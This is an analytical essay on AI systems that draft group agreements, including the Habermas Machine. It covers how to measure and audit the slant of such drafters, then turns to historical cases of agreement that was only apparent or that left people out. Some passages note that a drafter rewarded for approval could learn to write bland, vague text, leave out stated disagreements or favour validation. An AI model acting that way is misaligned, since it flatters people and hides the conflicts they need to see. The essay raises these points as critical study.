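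$$\text{score}(t) = \frac{(e_t - e_{\text{no}})\cdot(e_{\text{yes}} - e_{\text{no}})}{\lVert e_{\text{yes}} - e_{\text{no}}\rVert^2}$$

where $e_t$ is the list of numbers for text $t$. With two numbers per text instead of 768, "no" might be at (1, 1), "yes" at (5, 4) and a draft at (4, 1). The draft's score is then (3 × 4 + 0 × 3) / (4² + 3²) = 12/25 = 0.48, about halfway between the two sides.

The scores of people's written opinions correlated at 0.64 with the positions they gave on a rating scale, so the scores account for 41% of the variation in those positions (0.64 squared). That is good enough for comparing averages over many texts, but too rough for judging a single draft.

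For each group and question, the researchers then calculated the share of the machine's statements that were on the "agree" side of the group's median opinion. If slanted statements caused the shifts, groups with a higher share should have moved further toward agreement. The estimated slope was 0.11 (standard error 0.07, p = 0.152), which was not statistically significant.

The test makes a very large effect unlikely but can't rule out one big enough to matter. The 95% interval for the slope runs from about −0.03 to 0.25. Suppose all the statements on asylum had fallen on the "agree" side, instead of an even-handed half. At the top of the interval, that slant would have moved an extra 12.5% of people toward agreement, which is about the size of the real shift. At the best estimate, it would have moved 5.5%.

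The test could also miss some kinds of slant. If the machine tilted every group's statements by the same amount, a correlation would not detect it, because the groups would not differ. The score only measures movement between "yes" and "no", so it would not detect that a statement left out one side's best argument. No assembly group discussed the nine questions without the machine, so the test cannot show how far opinions would have moved without it.

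All five shifts were toward agreeing with the position as the researchers had worded it. A left-wing slant does not explain this well, because one of the five concerned national pride, which tends to appeal to the political right. A habit of saying yes does not explain the shifts by itself, because it would raise ratings before the discussion as well as after. But participants had just spent an hour looking for things to agree on, which may have made them more agreeable in general. Opinion on free childcare is some evidence against this, since it moved toward disagreement, though not significantly. Giving half the groups the opposite wording would have helped show whether general agreeableness caused the shifts.

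The paper's summary states that the shifts "were not attributable to biases in the AI", a stronger claim than the test can support. Two of the researchers, Bakker and Tessler, have since acknowledged that AI mediation can unintentionally favor certain viewpoints, according to The GovLab's *The Peacemaking Machine*.

### Does a machine look more objective than it is?

People may be less alert to slant if they think of machines as objective. Cohen and Kugelberg raised this concern about the Habermas Machine in the letter discussed earlier and called for research on how such perceptions affect outcomes, according to MINT Research's *Letter in Science (2025)*. Tessler and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply. Their later paper still treats it as an advantage that people saw the machine's statements as more impartial than the human mediators'.

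Other experiments give mixed evidence. In *For Me or Against Me?*, participants thought an AI assistant was a fairer judge of their work than a human research assistant. But in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, people rated a chatbot about half a standard deviation less neutral when it was labeled as an AI than when it was labeled as human. Among those who saw the AI label, people who believed machines are objective rated the chatbot as more neutral and changed their beliefs more. Cohen and Kugelberg may therefore be right about some participants but not the average one. Neither experiment involved a group statement.

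### What a small slant could do to a population

The edits that Tsirtsis and colleagues measured were mostly small. They also asked what would happen if an AI system made such edits throughout a social network, and adapted a standard model of how opinions spread. Opinions again run from 0 (against) to 1 (in favor). At each step, a person's opinion becomes a mixture of her original opinion, with weight $\lambda$, and the posts she reads, with weight $1-\lambda$. In the simplest version, the AI moves every post partway toward a fixed point $\nu$:

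$$f(x) = m x + (1-m)\nu$$

If everyone is equally stubborn and influence is evenly spread, average opinion eventually shifts by

$$\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda + (1-\lambda)(1-m)} \times (1-m)(\nu - \bar{x})$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average original opinion. The part after the multiplication sign is the slant from editing everyone's posts once. Suppose that $\bar{x}$ = 0.4, $\nu$ = 0.8, $m$ = 0.9 and $\lambda$ = 0.2. One round of editing moves the average post by 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04. The fraction is 0.8/0.28, or about 2.9, so average opinion ends up 0.11 higher, at 0.51. A population that leaned against the proposal now leans slightly in favor. The shift grows because people respond to edited posts, and the AI then edits their responses.

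The researchers also ran a simulation on a real network of about 80,000 Twitter users, using slants estimated from Gemma's edits and assuming that 60% of users let the AI edit their posts. The long-run shift on abortion was up to 8.9 times the slant from a single round. It was largest when people were easily influenced and the population was almost evenly split. These are predictions, and nobody has measured such a shift on a real platform. They also depend on the assumption that readers take the edited posts at face value, which seems less likely as more people learn to recognize AI writing.

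A statement for five people does not circulate like this, but the staged merging that Tessler and colleagues suggested for 1,000 residents might have a similar problem. If the drafter in the example above applied the same pull at each of the three stages, an average of 0.40 would rise to 0.44, then 0.48, then 0.51. The residents' votes at each stage could correct this if their choices included an unslanted draft.

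### Neutrality as balanced approval

To call a text slanted, one needs some idea of what a neutral text would be. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, define it by how people on both sides react. Let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be the two sides' average approval of an answer, from 0 to 1. They first discard any answer that could be replaced by one that pleases one side more without pleasing the other less. The answers that remain are called the Pareto frontier, $\mathcal{P}$. The neutral answer is the one on the frontier with the smallest gap in approval:

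$$y^* = \arg\min_{y \in \mathcal{P}} \left|s_1(y) - s_2(y)\right|$$

Without the first step, an answer that both sides hated equally would count as neutral.

The researchers took 200 questions on 20 issues, including abortion and gun control, from Reddit posts and collected answers from five AI models. They also had GPT-5.4 write answers from each side's point of view, and "balanced" answers with a paragraph for each side. 7,434 Americans stated their positions and each rated four answers without knowing which model had written them.

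| Answer | Approval, conservative side | Approval, liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| GPT, conservative | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT, liberal | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |

Four of the five models leaned liberal by default. Grok had almost no gap, but both sides usually liked some other answer at least as much, so it reached the frontier on only one of the 20 issues. The balanced answer was the most neutral on 12 of the 20. Each side's approval of it was less than 10% lower than for an answer written entirely from that side's point of view.

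An aggregation rule can produce slant. Using the same numbers, in a county where nine in ten residents are on the conservative side, the conservative answer would have an average approval of 0.71 and the balanced one 0.68. A drafter that maximized average approval would pick the conservative answer.

These results are more encouraging for chatbots than for a drafter, because the hospital's policy can't consist of one paragraph for each side. Abortion was also among the hardest issues. Conservatives' approval fell by 26% when a balanced answer replaced a one-sided one, apparently because they objected to including the other side at all. A participant who disliked the balanced answer on school vouchers wrote that there "are not two sides of this coin".

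### Swapping the sides

A test that takes less work is to ask a model for the same thing on behalf of each side and compare the results. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) did this with pairs such as socialism and capitalism, or gun control and gun rights. GPT-5.5 wrote a long list of harms when asked to criticize Christianity. When asked to do the same for Islam, it declined to make a "blanket attack" and offered a shorter critique of particular laws and movements, though neither response looks especially slanted alone.

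The researchers gave each model two scores, one for using similar framing on both sides and one for being equally willing to help. Both are necessary because a model can be consistent but useless if it hedges about everything, and one that eagerly argues whatever anyone asks can still be slanted each time. GPT-5.5 scored 38% on framing and 76% on helpfulness. Grok 4.1 Fast did best among the leading models, with 47% and 88%. A small model that the researchers trained for consistency rose from 21% to 62% on framing and from 52% to 95% on helpfulness. GPT-5.5 was also the judge, but the models ranked in the same order with other judges.

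Results for different versions of Grok 4.1 show that we can learn little about slant from any single test. Phan and colleagues found it the most consistent, and Stray and colleagues found almost no overall lean. On abortion, however, its default answers appealed more to the liberal side, while the context notes it wrote with X's instructions leaned pro-life. A board that chose a drafter for its score on a public test would still have to test it with the board's own instructions and question.

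OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic also run their own tests of political even-handedness. Stray and colleagues object that these tests look only for liberal or conservative slant in the American sense, define terms like "balance" loosely and do not include judgments from people on each side. In their survey, opinions on labor unions, for example, followed the liberal-conservative line only weakly, so a drafter could pass such a test and still favor employers in a contract dispute. But developers can run an automated test on every new version of a model, whereas a survey of 7,434 people is too slow and expensive for that.

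Some researchers think AI can't be fully neutral. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, a 2025 position paper by Fisher and colleagues, aims to show how to approximate neutrality. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) cites a related argument by Palomo Hernández that training data, goals and aggregation methods all contain assumptions about what deliberation is for.

The balanced-approval definition also depends on someone deciding what the sides are and whom to survey. On abortion, Stray and colleagues divided people by whether they thought it should be legal in most cases. A resident who wants a twelve-week limit and one who wants no limit would be in the same group if both answered yes. Dividing people differently could make a different text neutral. But people can test whether a text is neutral between two particular groups on a particular question, and that may be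 enough for a hospital board.

### What an auditor would need

An auditor could learn little about slant from the final text alone. A full log would include the question, the opinions in the order the model read them, the instructions, the exact model version, any translations, and every predicted and real ranking. Tsirtsis and colleagues could trace Grok's slant to one guideline because the instructions were public.

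Rejected drafts help show where a slant comes from. If all 16 candidates lean toward one side, the likely cause is the language model that wrote them. If the candidates are mixed but the simulated election keeps choosing those that lean one way, the likely cause is the reward model or the voting rule. Comparing the predicted rankings with the real ones, separately for each side, would help show which of those two is responsible.

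Participants also want some of these records. In *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026), people asked how developers had tested the system for bias. They worried that the AI might change their words, and they wanted to check its summaries against transcripts.

The auditor should also rerun the drafter with the sides swapped. Suppose a real group has three supporters of abortion at the hospital and two opponents. People could rewrite each opinion to argue the other side with equal force, which gives a mirrored group of two supporters and three opponents. If the first group's draft scores 0.62 on the scale from "no" to "yes", an even-handed drafter should give the mirrored group a draft near 0.38. If it scores 0.46 instead, the slant is

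$$\frac{0.62 + 0.46 - 1}{2} = 0.04$$

toward "yes". One pair proves little, because a language model writes a different draft each time. But if the scores typically vary by about 0.1 between runs, 50 pairs would measure the slant to within about 0.02, and the machine can write them in minutes.

The scoring program may itself be slanted, so residents from both groups should also rate a sample of the drafts without knowing which run each came from. Some differences between the drafts will be legitimate. If the law requires the hospital to perform abortions in an emergency, the mirrored draft can't simply reverse the original.

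An auditor can do all this only if the operator cooperates. Tsirtsis and colleagues doubt that European Union law requires developers to test for such slants or disclose them. The hospital board could require cooperation in the contract, along with a new audit whenever the supplier changes the model or the instructions.

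## When is an agreement only apparent?

A draft that favors neither side can still settle nothing. Two groups may endorse a sentence because each reads it differently, sign a text because an outsider is pressing them, or give a text a high score because it commits them to little. Such manufactured agreement comes from wording, pressure or the choice of measure rather than from positions the parties hold. It can look real at signing, but three tests help to expose it: whether the sides read the text alike, whether the people it binds accept it, and whether it lasts.

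### Three months or several years

Near the end of the Camp David summit, on the night of 16 September 1978, Carter and Begin discussed a freeze on new Israeli settlements in the West Bank and Gaza. They came away with different ideas of what Begin had promised.

*Note Prepared by President Carter* (Carter, 1978) describes a firm agreement with Begin. Carter had rejected Begin's suggestions of a three-month settlement freeze or one that covered only civilian settlements. By Carter's account, they then agreed on the exact wording, that "no new Israeli settlements will be established in this area" during the negotiations, and that Begin would put it in a public letter.

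Aharon Barak, Israel's attorney general, took notes at the same meeting. In these minutes, from the Israel State Archives, Begin calls a freeze "out of the question" and says Israel might build one military settlement in the Jordan Valley over the next three months. Carter reads out a sentence almost identical to the one in his own note and asks for it in writing. Begin replies, "I'll think about it, and tell you tomorrow," an answer that Carter's note leaves out.

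The next day Begin sent a letter that promised no new settlements during the negotiations "for the conclusion of the peace treaty". Those were the talks with Egypt over Sinai, which were supposed to take three months. Carter had understood the freeze to last through the talks on Palestinian self-government, which had no deadline. He rejected the letter, but he had already told Sadat that Begin had agreed, and Sadat signed that evening. According to Time's *The Frailties of Diplomacy*, Carter told Congress a day later that the freeze would last until there was an agreement on autonomy, which could take several years.

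Samuel Lewis, the US ambassador to Israel, considered three explanations in the State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in Israel to the Department of State*: Begin might have remembered the meeting correctly, he might have been too exhausted to understand what he was accepting, or he might have accepted it and backed out when his own party turned on him. Foreign Minister Moshe Dayan blamed whispering and side conversations during the meeting.

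Barak's notes are the best evidence, and they partly support each man. They show that Begin never said yes, but also that Carter told him "the negotiations" meant those on the West Bank and Gaza, so Begin had little basis for tying the sentence to Sinai. Memories also changed afterward. In the State Department's *Transcript of a Telephone Conversation*, from later that month, Carter tells Begin that nobody had discussed a five-year moratorium. The historian Ken Stein, who introduces the Israeli minutes, writes that Carter later insisted in public that Begin had promised one.

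Even the word "new" was open to argument. According to the CIA (1978), an Israeli general said about a week after the Camp David summit that two villages near Rafah were not "new settlements" because they had been almost finished before it.

Lewis tried to resolve the disagreement over the freeze with two extra sentences, which he read to Begin on 27 September. In the first, Begin would express hope for an agreement on self-government within three months. In the second, the parties would negotiate over any settlements after that. Begin accepted the first but refused the second on the grounds that it would give Arabs a veto, according to the State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in Israel to the Department of State* (1978). The disagreement continued after a clear explanation, so it was not a simple misunderstanding, and there had never been an agreement on the freeze.

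### The missing "the"

The governments that voted for UN Security Council Resolution 242 in 1967 knew that they disagreed about what it meant. The resolution calls for Israel to withdraw "from territories occupied in the recent conflict". Israel argues that it may keep some of them because the clause omits "the" or "all the" before "territories". But the equally official French text has *des territoires occupés*, or "from the occupied territories", as Naharnet's *The Tricky UN Resolution on Middle East Peace* explains.

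Lynk's *Conceived in Law* describes how the British ambassador, Lord Caradon, won a unanimous vote. He pointed to the indefinite wording when he spoke to the Americans and Israelis, but with the Arab delegations and the Soviet bloc he stressed the preamble, which rules out acquiring territory by war. Israel's foreign minister, Abba Eban, saw the wording as a loophole that allowed new borders. The Soviet delegate told the Council that the wording meant "all, and we repeat, all territories".

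Syria had no vote, but on the day of the vote its delegate warned at the UN Security Council's *1382nd Meeting* (1967) that the call for withdrawal was vague and had no time limit. As proof, he read out a news report that Israel "could live" with the British formula, which did not require a return to the prewar lines.

Lynk, a law professor, argues that the resolution requires full withdrawal, because most members of the Council said so when they voted and because international law forbids conquest. Defenders of the narrower reading reply that the Soviet Union tried to add the word "all" and failed. In 1969 Britain's foreign secretary told Parliament that the omission was deliberate. Both sides can therefore cite the record, and nobody has had the authority to impose one reading on them.

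Lynk credits the vague text with Israel's peace treaties with Egypt and Jordan. A clearer text would probably have failed. Two resolutions that demanded full withdrawal had fallen short of a two-thirds majority in the General Assembly, and Caradon thought none of the rival drafts in the Council could pass. But by 2007, when Lynk was writing, Israel had fully returned only one of the five territories it had captured, and had built settlements in others.

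### Agreement without shared reasons

A text can also leave out the reasons for an agreement, which is usually safer than leaving out its terms. The French philosopher Jacques Maritain, who took part in UNESCO's work on human rights in the late 1940s, told of someone who was astonished that champions of violently opposed ideologies had agreed on a list of rights. The champions answered that they agreed on the rights "on condition that no one asks us why".

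In December 1948 the UN General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights by 48 votes to none, with eight abstentions. A Catholic and an atheist could both endorse its ban on torture without first agreeing about God, the Catholic because God made human beings and the atheist because torture causes suffering.

The declaration was not a binding treaty, however. When governments began to write one, they argued over whether rights such as free speech belonged in the same document as rights such as housing. They ended up with two treaties, which the General Assembly did not adopt until 1966. People who disagree about why rights matter will probably disagree about which rights come first, and a binding text makes the second disagreement harder to avoid.

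The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein gave a general defense of such bargains in 1995, calling them "incompletely theorized agreements". People can support a law protecting endangered species because they feel a duty to nature, because they want stable ecosystems, or because a rare plant might yield a medicine. Sunstein argued that leaving the theory out lets people act together without having to give up their deepest beliefs, and makes it easier for them to change their minds later.

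One resident may accept the hospital's compromise, which excuses staff who object to abortion, because she shares their beliefs. Another may accept it because he is afraid that the nurses will quit. Both know what the hospital will do for now. But if a new drug changes how women end pregnancies, the policy may not cover it, and the two residents will have no shared reason to guide them in extending it.

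Sunstein also described the opposite case, in which people accept an abstract principle, such as "equal protection of the laws," but disagree about what it requires. Such phrases can work in a constitution because courts decide what they mean. The county hospital has no such court, so a policy of "compassionate care for all" would leave each side free to accuse the other of breaking it.

### When ambiguity buys time

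Ambiguity is more dangerous when one party can act on its own reading before the meaning is settled. Israel controlled the West Bank, so it could build settlements based on its reading, and Egypt could only protest. Every new house made the issue harder to reopen. If the unclear clause had covered something both countries had to do together, such as running a joint water project, neither could have gained much by acting alone. Ambiguity is also less dangerous when the parties have agreed on who will interpret the text. A union and an employer can leave "reasonable overtime" undefined if they have agreed in their contract to take disputes to an arbitrator.

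Vague terms can also keep others from joining an agreement. The Camp David accords gave Jordan a role in the talks on the West Bank, though King Hussein had not been at the summit. He sent the Americans questions about what the accords meant. According to the Israel State Archives' *Buyer's remorse?*, Begin told a US official that the Americans' answers were contrary to Camp David. Hussein never joined the talks.

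The same negotiators handled Jerusalem more honestly. Sadat had asked to delete the whole paragraph about the city. Instead of agreeing on a common text, he and Begin each wrote Carter a letter stating their own position, and the United Nations (1978) published the letters. Both men wanted the city to be undivided, but Sadat wanted Arab sovereignty over the Arab part and a joint city council, while Begin wrote that Jerusalem was "one city indivisible, the capital of the State of Israel".

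A drafter looking for overlap would have proposed that "Jerusalem should be undivided". Both leaders might have signed this and later accused each other of cheating. The letters did nothing to resolve the dispute over the city, but neither leader could claim that the other had promised him anything.

### When the members vote no

Negotiators can agree on what a text means and still be wrong about whether the people they represent will accept it. In September 2024, the leaders of the machinists' union at Boeing recommended a contract with a 25% raise over four years, calling it the best they had ever negotiated. About 33,000 workers could vote. Almost 95% of those who did rejected the contract, and the workers went on strike. In October, 64% rejected a second offer with a 35% raise, and in November, 59% accepted one with a 38% raise.

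Everyone understood the 25% raise, but the union's leaders misjudged how angry their members were, partly over a pension plan that the union had given up a decade earlier and did not get back in 2024. The "no" vote doesn't prove that the workers would have found the first contract intolerable, because voting "no" can also be a bargaining tactic, and this vote gained them another 13 percentage points.

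A ratification vote can also change how leaders describe what they have signed. Under the letters published by the American Presidency Project (1978), negotiations on the Egyptian peace treaty could not start until Israel's parliament, the Knesset, agreed to remove the settlers from Sinai. After 17 hours of debate, it approved the accords and the removal in a single vote, by 84 to 19. Begin relied on the opposition for his majority, and some of his oldest friends voted against him. He told Lewis that if he accepted the American wording on the West Bank freeze as well, "there would be a revolution in my own party". The vote strengthened the Sinai agreement but gave Begin a strong reason to insist on the narrowest reading of everything else.

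Citizens' assemblies, made up of randomly chosen members of the public, are a closer parallel to AI drafting. In 2004 an assembly in British Columbia spent most of a year studying voting systems, and 95% of its members (146 to 7) endorsed a new one. In the referendum that followed, 57.7% of voters supported it, short of the 60% it needed. The members had heard months of evidence and argument that most voters had not. Assemblies and voters sometimes agree more closely. In Ireland, 64% of an assembly's members voted in 2017 to allow abortion without restriction as to reason, and the next year 66% of voters repealed the constitutional ban.

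### Peace under pressure

An agreement can pass both of these tests and still fail when circumstances change. The political scientist Kyle Beardsley argued in 2008 that mediators who use threats and rewards make this more likely. Suppose a rebel group expects a net gain of 45 points from fighting on, and a proposed settlement is worth 40 points to it. The group will refuse. If an outside power adds aid worth 10 points for as long as the peace holds, the settlement is worth 50 and the rebels sign. If the aid later falls below 5 points, they do better by going back to war, even though the terms of the settlement are the same.

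Beardsley studied international crises since the end of the First World War. Mediation made peace more likely in the short run, but the benefit faded, and mediated crises were more likely to flare up again later, especially when the mediator had used a lot of leverage. In an earlier study, he and his colleagues found that mediators who applied pressure got formal agreements most often, while those who only helped the parties communicate did more to reduce tension in the long term.

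Suzanne Werner and Amy Yuen reached a similar conclusion in 2005 after studying ceasefires in wars between states since 1945. Ceasefires broke down sooner when third parties had pressed for them, and also when the fighting had gone back and forth without a clear winner. Werner and Yuen argue that a stable peace reflects what both sides expect would happen if they fought on. An outsider who stops a war early may leave the two sides with different expectations, and one of them may then want to resume fighting.

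Selection may distort these comparisons too, because outsiders press hardest in the wars that are hardest to end. Scott Gartner and Jacob Bercovitch argued in 2006 that mediated settlements tend to be short-lived for this reason, but that mediation itself helps them last. A short peace is also not necessarily a failure, because a ceasefire that fails after two years may have saved thousands of lives.

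The treaty that grew out of Camp David is an important exception to Beardsley's theory, or perhaps evidence for it. Carter used a great deal of leverage, and Egypt and Israel have kept the peace since 1979. But the theory predicts trouble when an outsider's support ends, and here it has not ended. The United States has given both countries billions of dollars in aid, and an international force still monitors Sinai.

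### How a good score can hide a disagreement

An AI drafter can fail the test of shared meaning even if it works perfectly, because people tend to rate vague sentences highly. In a hypothetical survey for the hospital, residents rate two drafts. Draft P is "The hospital will treat every pregnant woman with compassion and respect the conscience of its staff." Under draft Q, the hospital performs abortions only in emergencies, excuses staff who object, and pays for patients' transport to an outside clinic.

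The surveyor then asks whether draft P allows doctors to refer patients to that clinic. 12% of abortion opponents think it does, compared with 91% of supporters. She adds a sentence allowing these referrals and asks people to rate the draft again, then does the same with a sentence forbidding them.

| Text | Opponents who approve | Supporters who approve | Max-min agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 94% | 96% | 94% |
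| Q | 58% | 63% | 58% |
| P, with "Doctors may refer patients to the clinic" | 41% | 95% | 41% |
| P, with "Doctors may not refer patients to the clinic" | 92% | 33% | 33% |

Max-min agreement, the approval rate in the less satisfied group, picks P over Q by a wide margin. But the 94% combines approval of two different policies. The hospital will eventually have to tell its doctors whether they may refer patients, and P then falls to 41% at best, well below Q. A better measure would score a text separately under each possible reading $r$ and keep the highest result:

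$$a_{\text{clear}}(s) = \max_r \min_G a(s, r, G)$$

where $a(s, r, G)$ is the share of group $G$ that approves of text $s$ when everyone reads it as $r$. By this measure Q wins, 58% to 41%. The weakness is that someone has to think of the right question to ask. A language model could help by writing dozens of awkward cases for each draft, and residents from both groups could say how the draft would apply to them.

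The incentive to write vaguely grows with the size of the group, at least when a drafter needs everyone's approval. If each person has a 95% chance of accepting a specific clause, independently of the others, the chance that all of them accept it is 77% in a group of five but 0.6% in a group of 100. Tessler and colleagues warn that if their Habermas Machine sought endorsement from very large groups, it might produce "short, bland statements that say little of substance". Its statements for groups of five were informative, but nobody has shown that its statements for 1,000 people would be.

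*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* proposes that every AI-written statement include a "tension" line naming the value conflict that the statement leaves unresolved. For draft P, the line might read "We disagree about whether doctors may refer patients for abortions." This line would make some residents like the statement less, so a drafter rewarded for approval would learn to omit it. The organizer would have to require it.

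### Did people change their minds?

Participants in the Habermas Machine study seemed to do more than rate its statements highly. After each discussion, Tessler and colleagues asked them which text best expressed their current view. They chose the final group statement 66.6% of the time and their own original opinion 33.3% of the time. Yet 60.3% of the time, they reported that the discussion had not changed their view.

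These answers must overlap, since 66.6 + 60.3 − 100 = 26.9. So at least 26.9% of the time, people preferred the group's words to their own but did not think they had changed their minds.

Participants may have learned how to express what they already believed. They had only five minutes to write an opinion, and the group statements were about twice as long as their opinions. Someone who opposes a lower voting age may find a good new argument for her own position in the group statement. That would be useful, but it would not bring her closer to the other side.

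Persuasion probably explains part of the result too, since participants reported moving toward the group in 30% of rounds. The more they endorsed the final statement, the more their later positions reflected where the other members had started. Tessler and colleagues infer that a good statement allowed people to shift. The cause could also run the other way, since people already moving toward the group will like its statement more.

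Conformity is harder to rule out. The survey labeled one of the choices the "final group opinion", and participants had just spent 15 minutes helping to write it. The initial majority also grew in 29% to 32% of rounds, while the minority grew in 20% to 26%. However, everyone wrote in private, and groups that saw more statements on the majority's side did not move significantly further toward the majority (p = 0.37). Hardly anyone reported pressure, but people don't always notice when they conform, so these reports can't rule out conformity.

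Learning seems the best explanation for the 27%, and some mixture of all three for the rest. A better test would have the language model rewrite each person's original opinion at the same length and quality as the group statement. Participants would then choose between the two texts without knowing which was which. If most still picked the group's text, good writing could not be the reason.

### After the participants go home

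None of this shows what would happen in a ratification vote. No one appears to have held a vote on a Habermas Machine statement among the people it would bind. The machine's reward model predicts the reactions of participants who have written an opinion, while most of the county's residents would first see the hospital policy on a ballot or in the newspaper. Tessler and colleagues describe the machine's texts as proposals for people to approve or reject, and *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* proposes giving participants a veto.

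The hospital board could get an early warning cheaply by showing the draft to residents who took no part in writing it. Surveying 400 randomly chosen residents from each group would measure that group's approval to within about five percentage points. If 90% of the participants endorsed the text but only 55% of the surveyed residents did, the board would know before holding a vote that, as in British Columbia, support was much weaker among people who had not taken part.

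There is also almost no evidence on whether agreement through an AI drafter lasts. Habermas Machine participants answered their final questions within minutes of the discussion. In their later paper, Tessler and colleagues leave open whether people who never built trust in each other will accept and carry out a proposal in the long term. Researchers don't seem to have published any follow-up on whether participants still endorsed the same text weeks later.

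The nearest evidence is encouraging but comes from a different task. Thomas Costello and colleagues found in 2024 that a short conversation with an AI system reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20% on average, and the effect was just as large two months later. But those conversations were about facts, and the participants had nothing to give up afterward. A resident who endorses a compromise on abortion has to defend it to her family and church, as Begin had to defend his in the Knesset.

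### Should a drafter aim for agreement at all?

Some critics think the goal itself is wrong. Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that the Habermas Machine overemphasizes agreement and reduces people to producing and rating opinions in private. On this view, politics is partly about bringing conflicts into the open, and a machine that searches for wording people can accept will tend to hide them. The critique in Communications of the ACM similarly asks whether the machine finds only a "linguistic compromise" and creates an "illusion of consensus".

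Another critic, Volpe, objects that the machine is based on a misreading of Habermas, the philosopher it is named after. As *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* summarizes the argument, Habermas treated a kind of consensus as a precondition for deliberation, not its goal. People who argue in good faith must already accept, for example, that reasons count and that everyone may speak, but they can still disagree about abortion after deliberating.

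Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, support AI-assisted deliberation but warn that a system that pleases its users may make their deliberation worse, because people may prefer validation to challenge and agreement to productive disagreement. An AI drafter that learns from approval ratings has this risk.

Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement doesn't have to express a single view. People may endorse it as a fair record of a "settled disagreement", even if they don't share all of it. In a later paper, they borrow a definition from linguistics, in which common ground is what people accept for the purposes of a conversation without necessarily believing it deeply. A statement could take the form "The group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y" and leave Y for a vote or a negotiation. This would resemble the letters on Jerusalem, in which each leader recorded his own position.

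The reply is convincing about what such a system could do, but less convincing about what the experiments measured. Participants rated their endorsement by answering "do you personally agree with this statement?" One person may have answered yes because the statement matched her beliefs, and another because it described the argument fairly. Only the first has agreed to anything in dispute, but the ratings don't distinguish between them.

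It would be better to ask readers separately whether the text fairly records what people think and whether they would accept it as the hospital's policy. If 95% of each group answered yes to the first question and 40% to the second, the board would have a useful, accurate account of the disagreement but would still need a policy.

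## Who is left out of an agreed text?

Everyone who negotiates a text may understand and accept it, while others who must live with it had no say. Some are left out of the talks. Others take part but have too little influence to change anything, and others give their views but cannot find them in the summary. An AI drafter mainly affects the summary. Whoever runs the process still decides whom to invite and how much their objections count.

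### Self-rule without the Palestinians

The Camp David framework for the West Bank and Gaza, as reproduced by the United Nations, states that a lasting peace must involve "all those who have been most deeply affected by the conflict", but only Egypt and Israel signed it. Egypt, Israel and Jordan would decide how Palestinians would elect a self-governing authority and what powers it would have. Palestinians could take part in those decisions only as members of the Egyptian or Jordanian delegation. Their elected representatives would join later talks on the final status of the territories and vote on the result.

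Jordan had not attended the summit either, although the framework provided for joint patrols by Jordanian and Israeli soldiers. The UN General Assembly later condemned the framework for dealing with Palestinian territory without Palestinian participation, according to ADST, which publishes interviews with American diplomats. In one interview, Hermann Eilts, the US ambassador to Egypt, recalls that nobody was sure what "autonomy" meant. Palestinian negotiators might have insisted on a definition, since their people would live under that autonomy.

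The Palestinians were left out because Israel refused to talk to the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO), and the United States had promised Israel in 1975 not to negotiate with the PLO until it accepted Israel's right to exist. Waiting for a Palestinian delegation would probably have prevented the summit, and Egypt and Israel might not have made peace in 1979.

But the talks on self-rule stalled, and a Palestinian authority began work only in 1994, after Israel and the PLO had negotiated directly. Egypt and Israel, by contrast, had carried out nearly all of their agreement on Sinai by 1982. The comparison is partly unfair because the West Bank was a much harder subject than Sinai. The direct talks of the 1990s also failed to settle the West Bank's final status, so including the Palestinians was not enough by itself.

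### The firemen's contract

Nobody at Camp David had legal authority to speak for the Palestinians. Black firemen, who tended the boilers of steam locomotives on American railroads, did have a legal representative, but it worked against them. The US Supreme Court's *Steele v. Louisville & Nashville Railroad Co.* (1944) sets out the facts as Steele, one of these firemen, alleged them.

By law, the majority of a railroad's firemen chose the union that bargained for all of them. Most firemen were white, and they chose a union that barred Black members. In 1940 the union asked 21 railroads for terms that would eventually remove every Black fireman. The agreement of February 1941 limited Black firemen to 50% of the jobs in each class of service in each district. Until their share fell to that level, white men would get every new run and vacancy. The Black firemen learned of the agreement only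 after it took effect.

Steele was one of five Black firemen in a pool of desirable passenger jobs. That April the railroad and the union replaced all five with four white men, each with less seniority than Steele. He lost sixteen days of work and then got harder jobs at lower pay.

Alabama's highest court held that the union owed the minority nothing, but the US Supreme Court disagreed. Because the law prevented Steele from bargaining for himself or choosing another union, the Court held that the union's power over him carried a duty to represent everyone "without hostile discrimination, fairly, impartially, and in good faith". Where fairness required it, the union also had to give nonmembers notice of its plans and a hearing. FMCS, the federal mediation agency, traces the "duty of fair representation" in American labor law to this case.

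Under this duty, a contract could still favor some workers for relevant reasons, such as seniority or skill. The union could also keep refusing Black members, so Black workers gained a right to a hearing but no vote on who led the union. In LDF's *Marshall v Brotherhood of Locomotive Firemen and Enginemen*, a later petition from the archive of a civil rights law organization, Black firemen alleged that the discrimination had continued "unabated". That is one side's account, but a right to sue plausibly protected them less than membership would have.

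The county hospital's policy will also bind people who cannot go elsewhere. A survey of adult residents would miss patients from the next county, patients under 18, and nurses who commute from outside the area. By the Court's reasoning, the board owes them at least notice and a hearing, because the hospital is the only one for miles.

### Sufficient consensus

Membership would not have helped the Black firemen much if white members had outvoted them every time. South Africa's negotiators faced a similar problem in 1993, when 26 parties, governments and groups of traditional leaders met to plan the end of apartheid. They tried to decide by general consensus. When that failed, a chairperson could rule that there was "sufficient consensus", meaning enough agreement to proceed.

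The Supreme Court of South Africa quoted the rule in its judgment in *Government of the Self Governing Territory of KwaZulu v Mahlangu* (1993). Before ruling, the chair had to give dissenters time to look for wider agreement, for example through informal talks or an expert committee. Parties that still disagreed could record their objections but would, "in the spirit of co-operation, not hinder the process". In practice, agreement between the African National Congress and the white-led National Party government was usually sufficient.

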